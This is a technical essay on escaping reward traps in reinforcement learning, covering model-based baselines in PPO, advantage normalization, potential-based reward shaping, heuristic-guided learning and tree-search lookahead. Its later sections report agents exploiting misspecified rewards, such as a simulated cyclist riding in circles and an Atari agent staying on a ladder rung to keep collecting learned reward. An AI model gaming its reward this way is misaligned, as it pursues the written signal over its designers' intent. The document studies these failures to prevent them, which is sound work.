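The goal is clearly the better choice. With the training discount of γ = 0.998, the trap would be worth more only if the goal were over 1,150 steps further away. The risk of collision doesn't change this. A policy that reaches the goal 85% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 0.85 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 400 = 790 before discounting, far more than 100. This comparison assumes that the quadrotor collects the trap's reward once. If it could collect 100 at every step, staying there forever would be worth 100 / (1 − 0.998) = 50,000, far more than reaching the goal.

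Lyu and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with the version that used value iteration and a fixed baseline. As training went on, ordinary PPO reached the trap more and more often, while PPO with the model's values reached the goal more and more often. Their final policies flew to the trap and the goal, respectively. Since the task, reward and exploration were the same, the result suggests that changing the baseline can determine where a learner ends up.

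They attributed the difference to the accuracy of the gradient estimates. To approximate the true gradient, they collected 102,400 samples with the initial policy. They then estimated the gradient from smaller numbers of samples, averaged over 100 random selections, and measured the cosine between the estimate and the approximate true gradient. The estimates with the model's baseline agreed better with the true gradient at every sample size, and the advantage was largest with few samples. The result was the same whichever of the two baselines they used to calculate the true gradient.

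They repeated the measurement with policies from iterations 20, 40 and 60. When the policies came from runs heading for the goal, the two baselines gave similar gradient directions, and the model's baseline was mostly more accurate. When the policies came from runs heading for the trap, the directions were completely different, even with many samples.

Lyu and colleagues also made two measurements related to the size of the updates, at least one of them apparently on the car. Over 150 iterations, the advantages of ordinary PPO shrank to a narrow range around zero, while those calculated with the model's baseline stayed widely spread. They took this as a sign that ordinary PPO had little signal left for changing its policy. They also calculated 1,024 single-sample gradients at each iteration and found that their variance was about the same for both methods.

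### Why a baseline can matter at all

Vᴹ depends only on the state, so using it as the baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. How, then, can it change the outcome of learning?

A single choice between the two rewards of Trap-Goal shows what the baseline changes. Suppose the policy chooses the goal with probability 0.01 and the trap with probability 0.99, and let its only parameter be the log-odds of the goal, or log(0.01/0.99). The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.99 if the learner has just chosen the goal and −0.01 if it has chosen the trap. With a learning rate of 1, the updates are

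after the goal: 0.99 × (1,000 − b)  after the trap: −0.01 × (100 − b)

The policy's average reward is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, which is the baseline that ordinary PPO tries to learn. Compare this with no baseline and with a model's estimate of 600:

| Baseline | Update after the trap | Update after the goal | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +990 | +8.91 | 98.6 |
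| 109 | +0.09 | +882 | +8.91 | 87.8 |
| 600 | +5 | +396 | +8.91 | 38.9 |

The average progress is the same in all three rows, but without a baseline all the progress comes from the 1% of trials that reach the goal, and each visit to the trap undoes a little of it. With a baseline of 600, more than half of the average progress comes from visits to the trap. In the 37% of 100-trial batches that contain no visit to the goal, the learner therefore moves towards the trap if the baseline is 0, hardly moves if it is 109, and moves towards the goal if it is 600.

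The difference grows as the learner falls deeper into the trap. If the probability of the goal drops to 0.0001, the policy's average reward is 100.09. A visit to the trap then raises the log-odds of the goal by only 0.000009 with this average as the baseline, but by 0.05 with a baseline of 600. The average update is 0.09 in both cases, but with the policy's own average, practically all of it comes from visits to the goal, which happen about once in 10,000 trials.

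In this example, the higher baseline also lowers the variance. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the variance for any baseline is the lowest possible variance plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline. Here the lowest possible variance is zero, at a baseline of 991, and the formula is

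variance = 0.0099 × (991 − b)²

But the variance alone doesn't determine how the learner behaves. A baseline of 1,382 gives the same variance as one of 600, because both are 391 away from 991. With the higher baseline, a visit to the trap moves the log-odds by +12.8, but a visit to the goal moves them by −378, because even the goal's reward is below the baseline. Chung and colleagues made a version of this comparison with raised and lowered baselines.

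The model does not have to be very accurate for this purpose. An estimate of 300 or 900 would also push learning in the right direction after every visit, although the updates would differ in size.

### A disappointing outcome doesn't show the way to the goal

With only two choices, making the trap less likely automatically makes the goal more likely. A quadrotor has many more ways to act, and most of them lead to neither place. Suppose there is a third option, a crash that gives −400, and a softmax policy chooses the trap with probability 0.94, the crash with 0.05 and the goal with 0.01. After a visit to the trap, a baseline of 600 changes the preferences as follows:

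| Option | Change after a visit to the trap | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Trap (100) | −30 | +15.0 |
| Crash (−400) | +25 | −24.2 |
| Goal (1,000) | +5 | +9.2 |

The learner moves away from the trap, but mostly towards the crash, which gains five times as much as the goal because it is five times as probable. The learner finds out that the trap was disappointing, but not which of the other options would have been better.

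The last column is a problem for the explanation based on accurate gradients. It shows the average update, which is the same for every baseline, and the trap gains more from it than the goal does, for the reason Mei and Osband identified. The crash pulls the average reward down to 84, so the trap looks better than average. A learner that estimated this gradient perfectly would first move further into the trap. A more accurate gradient therefore helps only if the true gradient already favors the goal.

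In a task with several steps, the learner can even penalize a good action more than a bad one. In the corridor with a trap worth 100 two steps to the left and a goal worth 1,000 forty steps to the right, the exact optimal value of the starting cell is 135. With that value as the baseline, an agent that goes straight to the trap has a return of 95, so its first step left gets a weight of 95 − 135 = −40. If the agent first steps right, then turns round and walks to the trap, its return is only 86, and the step right, though correct, gets a weight of −50.

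The optimal values do contain the missing information, but in the values of the neighboring cells. After a step right, the discounted value of the next cell is still 135. After a step left, it is 122. A learner that compared these numbers would know at once which way to go. Subtracting the value of the current cell from the complete return makes no use of the comparison, because both actions start in the same cell. (Over a complete episode, this subtraction is equivalent to using the values for potential-based shaping without a further baseline.)

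Continuous actions further weaken the push away from the trap. PPO typically draws an action, such as a motor's thrust, from a bell curve around a mean, and a penalty moves the mean away from the action just tried. The learner tries actions on both sides of the mean, so if nearly all of them end in the trap and get about the same penalty, the pushes mostly cancel. The policy still moves randomly, and it moves more when the baseline is further above the returns. This movement could help the quadrotor find the goal by accident.

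The two-choice example shows that a baseline can decide the outcome, but not that it did so in this way on Trap-Goal. A policy gradient computed from complete returns would lead to the goal only with some luck, or if the true gradient already pointed there.

### Normalization may cancel the push

Advantage normalization, a common detail in PPO code, raises a further doubt. Lyu and colleagues followed the PPO implementation in OpenAI Baselines, a reinforcement-learning code library whose name is unrelated to baselines in the sense used here. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that before each update, this implementation takes the advantages in the current small batch of samples, subtracts their average from each one, and divides the result by their standard deviation.

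Subtracting the average removes the effect of any constant shift in the baseline. In a batch with 99 visits to the trap and one to the goal, the normalized advantages are −0.10 for the trap and 9.95 for the goal, whether the baseline was 0, 109 or 600. If all 100 trials end in the trap, every normalized advantage is zero, so the push of +5 disappears.

Normalizing the advantages does not remove differences between states. Suppose every path to the trap passes a fork, where the model's value is 600, and then a dead end next to the trap, where it is 300. Without discounting, the learner gets a return of 100 from both places, so the advantages are −500 and −200. After normalization they are −1 and +1. The learner becomes less likely to repeat its choice at the fork, which is useful, but more likely to repeat its choice in the dead end, even though both choices led to the trap.

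Normalization would also undermine the explanation that ordinary PPO stalls because its advantages are close to zero, since dividing by the standard deviation gives small advantages the same spread as large ones. Adam, the optimizer used in these experiments, has a similar effect because it scales its steps to the typical size of the gradients. Small advantages can still be mostly noise, but their size alone would not keep the policy from changing.

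The experiments on Trap-Goal probably normalized the advantages, because they followed OpenAI Baselines, but this step would have been easy to switch off. The gradient measurements are weak evidence that it was included. If the advantages are much more widely spread with the model's baseline, the gradients should vary more too, yet their variance was about the same as in ordinary PPO. Normalization would explain this, but so would a narrower range of actions in ordinary PPO, because a policy that varies its actions less produces larger gradients for the same advantage.

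According to the ICLR Blog Track, a large study by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages in this way made little difference to performance. That doesn't settle the question for a fixed baseline, because an ordinary value network already keeps the average advantage near zero, so subtracting the average changes little. When a fixed baseline is hundreds of points above the returns, subtracting the average removes most of the signal.

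### Why the gradients could differ even with many samples

In theory, the estimates with the two baselines have the same average, so they should converge as the number of samples grows. But when Lyu and colleagues used policies from runs heading for the trap, the estimates pointed in different directions regardless of the sample size.

One possible reason is that 102,400 samples were too few. If an episode takes 140 steps, the length of the quadrotor's planned paths, this is about 730 episodes. A policy that reaches the goal once in 1,000 episodes then has a 48% chance of never reaching it in those samples. Without a visit to the goal, even the gradient treated as the true one does not reflect the larger reward. In the two-choice example, every trial then gives −1 with a baseline of 0 and +5 with a baseline of 600, so the two estimates point in opposite directions even when the learner averages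 many such trials. This explanation also fits the finding that the directions were similar for policies heading for the goal, since their samples would include the larger reward.

If this is the reason, the high cosine of the model's baseline is less informative than it seems, because an approximate gradient that misses the goal is a poor standard for accuracy. If the smaller samples came from the same set of 102,400, then as the sample grew, each estimate would approach the approximate gradient calculated with the same baseline, even if that gradient was wrong.

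Another possibility is that the model's values entered the return itself. The implementation in OpenAI Baselines collects segments of fixed length, which can end before an episode does. ICLR Blog Track describes how the implementation then fills in the rest of the episode with the value network's estimate for the last state. With Vᴹ as the value network, a segment that ends halfway to the goal could get a return of 800 or more before the quadrotor has ever reached it, while a segment that ends in the trap gets at most 100. The learner would then receive information about which actions lead towards the goal. The average gradient would also change, and collecting more samples would not remove the difference.

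Lyu and colleagues intended to avoid this in their main experiments by setting λ, the parameter that controls how much a return relies on estimated values, to 1. For complete episodes, this gives returns made up only of actual rewards. If a segment stops in the middle of an episode, the return still includes the estimated value of the last state, unless the code handles such cases separately.

They also tested λ = 0.95 and 0.85 to let the model's values influence the returns. PPO with the model's values still learned much faster than ordinary PPO, but its average performance fell somewhat as λ decreased. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the simplified model's errors did more harm when the returns relied more on its values.

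A test with another algorithm shows the same difference from a true baseline. TD3 learns estimates of Q(s, a) and adjusts the policy to increase them. Lyu and colleagues replaced the values it learns from with

r(s) + γVᴹ(s′)

where s′ is the state after the action. In 5 runs on each robot, the modified version overtook ordinary TD3 at around iteration 50. On the quadrotor, ordinary TD3 did start to improve eventually, at around iteration 280. The result supports the usefulness of the model's values, but not the claim about baselines, because the value of s′ depends on the action and so shows directly which action is better.

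PPO's update is another, probably smaller, source of differences. The proof about baselines applies to the plain gradient of the policy that collected the samples. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and limits how much those updates can change an action's probability, here to roughly 20%. Whether the limit applies to an increase or a decrease depends on the sign of the advantage, and therefore on the baseline.

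A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. It would run PPO on complete episodes only, with and without normalization, and add a constant to the ordinary value function to raise its average to that of the model's values. If the constant works as well as the model, optimism alone is enough. If it fails, the differences in the model's values between states matter.

### Later versions and missing comparisons

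Trap-Goal has one layout, with the trap in a fixed position and a reward at the goal ten times as large as the trap's. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the distance to the trap or the size of its reward, so it's unclear how strong a trap the method can overcome. They stopped training on the original car and quadrotor tasks after 300,000 samples because ordinary PPO was making no visible progress. These results show a large difference in speed, but not that ordinary PPO would have stayed stuck indefinitely.

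The 2021 version of the work did not compare the method with an algorithm designed for exploration. A fair comparison would include one, such as an algorithm with the novelty bonuses that helped agents on MysteryPath without a map. Chung and colleagues proved that, in bandits, a learner converges to the best action even without a bonus if it samples every action with a sufficiently high probability at each step and corrects for the difference between its policy and the way it samples.

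Lyu's thesis partly fills this gap. It compares the final returns with those of PPO with several strengths of entropy bonus, and tests other forms of baseline. But an entropy bonus is a weak comparison on a task that requires a long, coordinated flight. The thesis also repeats the gradient comparison and again finds better agreement with the true gradient at every sample size.

The thesis also computes the model's values differently. It uses MPC, which requires a cost function, typically the distance to a goal region that the designer specifies. The designer therefore chooses the goal in advance, whereas value iteration determines which of the simple model's two rewards is worth pursuing. The MPC baseline may be just as useful to the learner, but its success is weaker evidence about whether a model can identify a trap.

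No one seems to have independently replicated Trap-Goal. The closest later work is *Physics-Guided Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Swimming in Turbulence* (2024), which also replaces the learned value function with one guided by a physical model of the environment. But it deals with a different problem and does not test whether the replacement gets a learner out of a trap.

Another open question is what happens if the model is wrong about the goal. Lyu tested the method on the car with different amounts of noise in the match between full and simplified states. This noise blurs the values, but a model can also be systematically wrong, for example by omitting an obstacle that blocks the only way to the goal. The trap, at 100, is then the best outcome the quadrotor can reach, while the baseline remains at, say, 600. The rule for updating the baseline can't correct the error, because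 it depends on returns that never occur.

The average gradient would still be right, but noisier updates would make it harder to follow. Suppose the learner now ends up in the trap half the time and crashes the other half. The average update is 125 towards the trap. With the policy's own average reward of −150 as the baseline, every update is exactly this size. With the model's value of 600 as the baseline, the updates have a standard deviation of 375, three times the average update, and a visit to the trap makes another crash more likely.

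## Model values added to the reward

The optimal values of neighboring cells show which way the goal lies, but a learner that only subtracts a baseline from its complete return does not use them. Reward shaping can use them because it gives every step an extra reward that can depend on where the step leads.

Such additions easily go wrong. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

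F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Discounting aside, a move to a state with a higher potential brings a bonus, and moving back takes the bonus away again.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁))

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel, and the same happens to every potential except the first and the last:

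shaped return = G₀ − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the last term is zero, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

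*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent can come to prefer the wrong end state when end states have nonzero potentials. In its example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the end state with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. The potential must also be zero at the state where a time limit ends an episode, although that state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

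Ng and colleagues also proved that additions of this form are the only ones guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the designer knows nothing about the task's rewards and transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policy.

### The corridor with its optimal values as the potential

In the corridor with the trap worth 100 on the left and the goal worth 1,000 on the right, the optimal value is 135.3 at the start, 128.5 one cell to the left and 142.4 one cell to the right. With these values as the potential, and zero at both ends, the rewards become:

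| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the start to the left | 0 | 0.95 × 128.5 − 135.3 = −13.2 |
| Into the trap | 100 | 100 − 128.5 = −28.5 |
| From the start to the right | 0 | 0.95 × 142.4 − 135.3 = 0 |
| Into the goal | 1,000 | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |

All the intermediate steps toward the goal also get zero. An agent that looks only at the next shaped reward now walks right instead of toward the 100 in the trap. The discounted total for the trap is −13.2 − 0.95 × 28.5 = −40.3, which is the original 95 minus the potential of the start, as the proof requires.

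In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that using the optimal values as the potential makes all optimal values of the shaped task zero, which would make learning easy. But anyone who has the exact optimal values has already solved the task, so the practical hope is that rough values from a simpler model are good enough.

The terminal condition matters a great deal here because the trap and the goal are different end states. Suppose the model leaves out that the trap ends the episode, and so assigns the trap cell a potential of 122.1, as if the agent could still walk from there to the goal. The shaped reward for entering the trap is then 100 + 0.95 × 122.1 − 128.5 = 87.5 instead of −28.5. If the goal's potential is still zero, the trap becomes the best outcome under the shaped reward.

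### With complete returns, shaping is a baseline

The same cancellation works from any step t onward, so if the potential is zero at the end, the shaped return from step t is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). A policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns therefore multiplies each gradient by the same number as it would with the original reward and Φ as the baseline. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence for the policy gradient in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*.

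So the shaped rewards in the table help such a learner less than they seem to. If the agent steps right, turns round and walks into the trap, its four shaped rewards are 0, −13.9, −13.2 and −28.5. The zero correctly marks the first step as good, and the negative rewards mark the later steps as bad. But the learner adds them all up, so the first step gets the same misleading weight of −50 as it does when the optimal values are the baseline.

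If the learner also subtracts a value function of its own, even the effect of the baseline can disappear. Under the shaped reward, every policy's values fall by Φ, so an accurate value function is V − Φ, and the weight is

(Gₜ − Φ(sₜ)) − (V(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ)) = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

This is the weight without shaping, so with complete returns the potential matters only while the learned value function is inaccurate, for example because it starts near zero.

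### What short returns add

Many learners don't wait for the complete return, and replace its later part with estimated values. The standard method for policy gradients comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which interprets it as a form of reward shaping. The value function V serves as the potential, δₜ is the shaped reward at step t, and the weight of an action is

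δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1 this is the complete return minus a baseline. With λ = 0 only the current step counts. If V stays fixed at the corridor's optimal values, the weight of the agent's first step depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Left, then into the trap | Right, then back into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −26.7 | −12.6 |
| 0.8 | −34.9 | −30.7 |
| 0.95 | −38.9 | −44.2 |
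| 1 | −40.3 | −49.5 |

Below about λ = 0.87, the learner penalizes the step toward the trap more than the step toward the goal, even though both episodes ended in the trap. It therefore learns which direction to go before it has ever seen the goal. A baseline cannot do this, and the average update is no longer the true policy gradient. A learner with short returns follows the model's values, so it can go the wrong way if those values are wrong.

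Q-learning updates after every step. Murphy notes that, for an agent with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to setting the initial value estimates to the potential and then learning from the original reward. The potential is a first guess that experience gradually overwrites.

How much this guess helps depends on the learner's initial value estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent the exact optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The best moves then earned zero reward, and all others earned less. The agent learned the route quickly when its initial estimates were zero, though its performance took much longer to stabilize. When they were 1 or −1, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

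If the estimates start too high, every move returns less than expected, so the agent has to try them all, often several times. If they start too low, even a poor move can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. A low baseline in policy-gradient learning causes much the same repetition.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step, initial estimates of zero and γ = 0.95, their formula gives a constant of −20. This adds 1 to the reward of each ordinary step, which cancels the step penalty. But it also adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. Only the recommended constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, and some of its five runs still failed. The failed runs kept returning to a place where the time limit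 had once ended an episode. So a shaping reward that satisfies the theorem can still keep a learner returning to the wrong place for a long time. The problem didn't appear in their tests with neural networks.

### Where the potentials come from

The simplest potentials are estimates that a person writes down. Klassen describes one for a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. Like the cost function in Lyu's thesis, this requires someone to choose the goal in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Kaelbling, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead takes the estimates from general-purpose heuristics that planning programs use. Language models can also write potentials.

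In Canonaco and colleagues' method, a designer simplifies the task instead. The method then solves the simple version by value iteration and uses its optimal values as the potential. They tested this on three Atari games with DQN, over 10 runs each. The shaped learner used a plain neural network whose input was the game's memory, a list of 128 numbers. They compared it with the same network without shaping and with a standard network that learns from the screen image.

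| Game | What the model leaves out | States in the model | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | The cars | 177 | Learned faster than without shaping, but ended below the image network |
| Q*Bert | The enemies | 1,172,830 | Matched the image network with about a quarter of the interactions |
| Venture | The enemies and everything inside the rooms | 106,929 | Best of the three by a wide margin |

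The gain was largest in Venture, where the agent has to carry out a long plan before it gets any reward. Canonaco and colleagues didn't shape the reward inside Venture's rooms, because the monsters there are so aggressive that a shortest path to the treasure that ignored them would have misled the agent.

These experiments show that a crude model can provide useful potentials, but they provide little evidence about traps. Canonaco and colleagues chose the games for their range of difficulty, not because they contain a small reward that competes with a larger one. DQN also learns from single steps, so the results don't apply to a policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns, for which the potential is only a baseline.

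Most tests with distractors evaluate rewards that the learner builds from its own experience, as in Devidze's comparison. Devidze's method, ExploRS, learns an additional reward and combines it with an exploration bonus. The bonus is useful because a reward learned only from past returns contains no information about a goal that the agent hasn't found.

*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) computes guidance rewards from the agent's own past episodes, without outside information. The method rewards each action with the average return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, of all past episodes in which the agent took that action in the same state. On a 50-by-50 grid with feedback only at the end of each episode, this worked better than the original reward. In the corridor, however, if the agent had only ever found the trap, the method would give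 the highest reward to the steps that lead there.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Even with a perfect potential, most algorithms still try to estimate returns over the full length of the task. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the horizon as well. They start from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value function, and change both the reward and the discount factor:

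reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)  discount: λγ

With λ = 1, this is the original task. With λ = 0, the agent only has to find the action with the highest r + γh(s′), without estimating later rewards. For values in between, the heuristic replaces the share of later rewards that the smaller discount factor removes. This λ defines the task the agent solves, not how it estimates returns. During training, λ normally rises toward 1, so the agent relies on the heuristic at first and on its own experience later.

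The heuristic has to be good for this to work. With h = 0 the method merely lowers the discount factor, and in the corridor λ = 0.99 is already enough to make the trap the better choice. Cheng and colleagues split an agent's shortfall into a part that comes from imperfect learning on the modified task and a bias that comes from the modification itself. If h is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

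(1 − λγ)² ε / (1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9, the bound is 8.4ε. The goal in the corridor is worth 40 more than the trap, so a perfect learner is guaranteed to avoid the trap if the heuristic is off by less than about 4.8 everywhere. This requirement is strict because the bound covers the worst case. Larger errors are often harmless if they don't change the order of the states.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states that closely resembles a trap task. A reward of 0.1 lies two steps to the left of the starting state, and the better route, to the right, begins with a loss of 0.2. They used two heuristics with λ = 0.5. The agent didn't find the best policy when the heuristic was the value function of a short-sighted policy. It did find it when the heuristic was the value function of a policy that moves at random, although the random policy earns even less than the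 short-sighted one from the starting state. The random policy's values helped because they rose in the same direction as the optimal ones.

This won't work on every task. In the corridor, the random policy's values would be a bad heuristic because they favor the trap. The values an agent learned while trapped would be bad for the same reason.

They also show that a heuristic that is too low is safer than one that is too high, provided that in every state, taking the best single step and then receiving the heuristic's value is worth at least as much as the heuristic's value for that state. Models that leave out obstacles tend to overestimate. High estimates help some other algorithms, though. Grześ cites a proof that R-max, which explores by assuming that unknown states are valuable, keeps its guarantees if the potential is never below the optimal value. An optimistic model can help a learner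 that tests the model's estimates by exploring, but a learner that shortens its horizon relies on those estimates without testing them.

In simulated robot tasks with 30 runs per method, heuristic-guided learning with soft actor-critic was faster overall than soft actor-critic alone. On an arm-reaching task with almost no feedback, soft actor-critic struggled both alone and with potential-based shaping, while the heuristic-guided version reached the best performance much sooner. On the other tasks, where the heuristic came from returns collected by earlier agents, potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the changed scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive.

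The comparison somewhat favors the guided method, because its λ schedule was tuned separately for each task and heuristic. In a one-legged hopping task, learning was best with λ close to 0.95 throughout and got worse above 0.98, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from the shorter horizon. In a swimming task, the guided agent learned faster but possibly settled on a worse solution, which may be a drawback of the shorter horizon.

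### A wrong potential

The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, however bad the potential is, but it doesn't limit the time needed to find that policy. Suppose a model of the corridor contains the trap but not the goal. It gives potentials of 95 at the start, 100 one cell to the left and 90.25 one cell to the right. The two steps into the trap then get shaped rewards of zero, and the first step toward the goal gets −9.3. Every further step to the right also gets a negative reward, until the last one gets 987. The goal is still worth 40 more than the trap, but the agent has to take 39 steps with negative rewards in a row to find that out. With short returns, this potential steers the learner into the trap.

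Even a potential that rises steadily toward the goal can send the wrong signal, because the discount applies to the new state's potential but not to the old one's. Say the potential rises by 25 with each cell to the right of the start. A step right from the cell k steps along then gets

0.95 × 25(k + 1) − 25k = 23.75 − 1.25k

which is negative from the twentieth cell on. Going left is still worse by 47.5, but an agent whose estimates start at zero sees the correct step as a disappointment the first time it tries it. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially.

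These difficulties may help explain why engineers often don't rely on the theorem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful robotics applications have used simpler bonuses that don't guarantee the best policy stays the same.

### Bonuses that create a trap

Without that guarantee, a bonus can make the agent go in circles. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, and without discounting the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever. If the bonus instead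 comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4, and the same loop gives 2 − 4 = −2.

Klassen's bonus changes which policy is best. A smaller bonus can create a trap even when reaching the goal is still the best outcome. Suppose a designer wants to help the agent through the corridor and adds a bonus of c each time it enters the cell halfway to the goal, 20 steps to the right. An agent that circles, repeatedly stepping out of the cell and back in, collects c every second step, which is worth c / (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3c. Walking on to the goal is worth c + 358. If c is below about 39, the goal is still better, but circling is a new trap. With c = 10, circling is worth 103 and walking on is worth 368. If c is above about 39, circling is the best policy, and the designer has written the wrong reward. In both cases, circling earns nothing under the original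 reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyze how little it takes to cause the second kind of failure. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to a state that has a reward of −1 and is only a means to the goal. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

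With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy always moves on and earns 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the written reward gives 5 for the intermediate state, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns only 1.03, because the agent then has to wait about 100 steps for its next chance. So the best policy under the written reward stays in the intermediate state forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

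Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They define this confusion as writing a reward that mixes the true reward with the optimal value function. Shaping with the optimal values uses the same information but rewards changes in value, so an agent gains nothing from a state's high value by staying there.

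A reward learned from human judgments can contain this confusion without anyone intending it. Marklund and colleagues show that this happens when people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, but the learning method assumes that they compare only immediate rewards. With enough data, the method then learns the value function, apart from a constant.

They see a similar effect in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key that it needs to finish the level. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, since a player there is close to the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it could collect the learned reward again and again, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

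Marklund and colleagues caution that learned rewards in such games probably don't fit their exact definition, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the ladder. Converting the learned reward into a potential would remove the incentive to stay on the rung, but it would also turn any genuine reward in it into a difference that cancels out. A designer would first have to know which part of the learned reward represents the goal and which part represents progress toward it, and can't determine this from the human judgments alone.

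## Looking ahead with a model

A potential condenses what a model predicts about the future into one number per state. If the model can also predict where each action leads, a learner can use it to try out several steps before taking them, which is called lookahead. The learner can start from the values of its current policy, even if they are poor, and check whether another sequence of actions would do better.

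### Policy Gradient with Tree Search

Koren and colleagues built lookahead into the policy-gradient update with a method called Policy Gradient with Tree Search. It uses the Bellman operator T, which turns one table of action values into another:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxᵦ Q(s′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P gives their probabilities according to the model, and b ranges over the actions in s′. Each application of T lets the agent choose one more action freely before it goes back to following its current policy. The method applies T m times to the values Q of the current policy and then updates

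π(· | s) ← proj[π(· | s) + η d(s) (TᵐQ)(s, ·)]

Here η is the step size, d(s) is again the time the policy spends in s, and proj moves the result to the nearest set of valid probabilities. With m = 0, this is ordinary policy gradient. The update still includes the factor d(s), so the method changes the policy only in states the agent visits, whereas earlier lookahead methods had to update every state.

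The maximum in T makes the difference. Koren and colleagues contrast it with a tree search that simulates the current policy for several steps to estimate its values more accurately. On the ladder from the earlier section, such a search would only confirm that a step to the right is worth nothing to an agent that then goes left. (The search in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also compares different moves, so the contrast doesn't cover every use of tree search.)

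If the model and the values fit in a table, the amount of computation grows only linearly with m. In the corridor with the trap worth 100 and the goal worth 1,000, an agent that always goes left needs m = 39 to see the goal. That takes 39 sweeps over 82 pairs of cell and action, or about 3,200 small calculations per update. Trying every sequence of 40 actions separately would mean checking about 1.1 trillion of them. Large tasks don't allow such a table, so they lose this advantage.

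### Four steps up the ladder

On the ladder, where only going right in s₄ brings a reward, the initial policy always goes left. With γ = 0.9, going right has the following values after m applications of T:

| m | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.54 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 4.10 |

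The agent spends all its time in s₀, so only the first column affects the update. Up to m = 3, both actions in s₀ are worth zero and the policy doesn't change. At m = 4, going right becomes the better action. The agent then begins to reach s₁, where going right is also better, and its policy keeps improving. In Koren and colleagues' runs, the learner stayed stuck up to depth 3, found the best policy at depth 4, and gained nothing more from deeper search.

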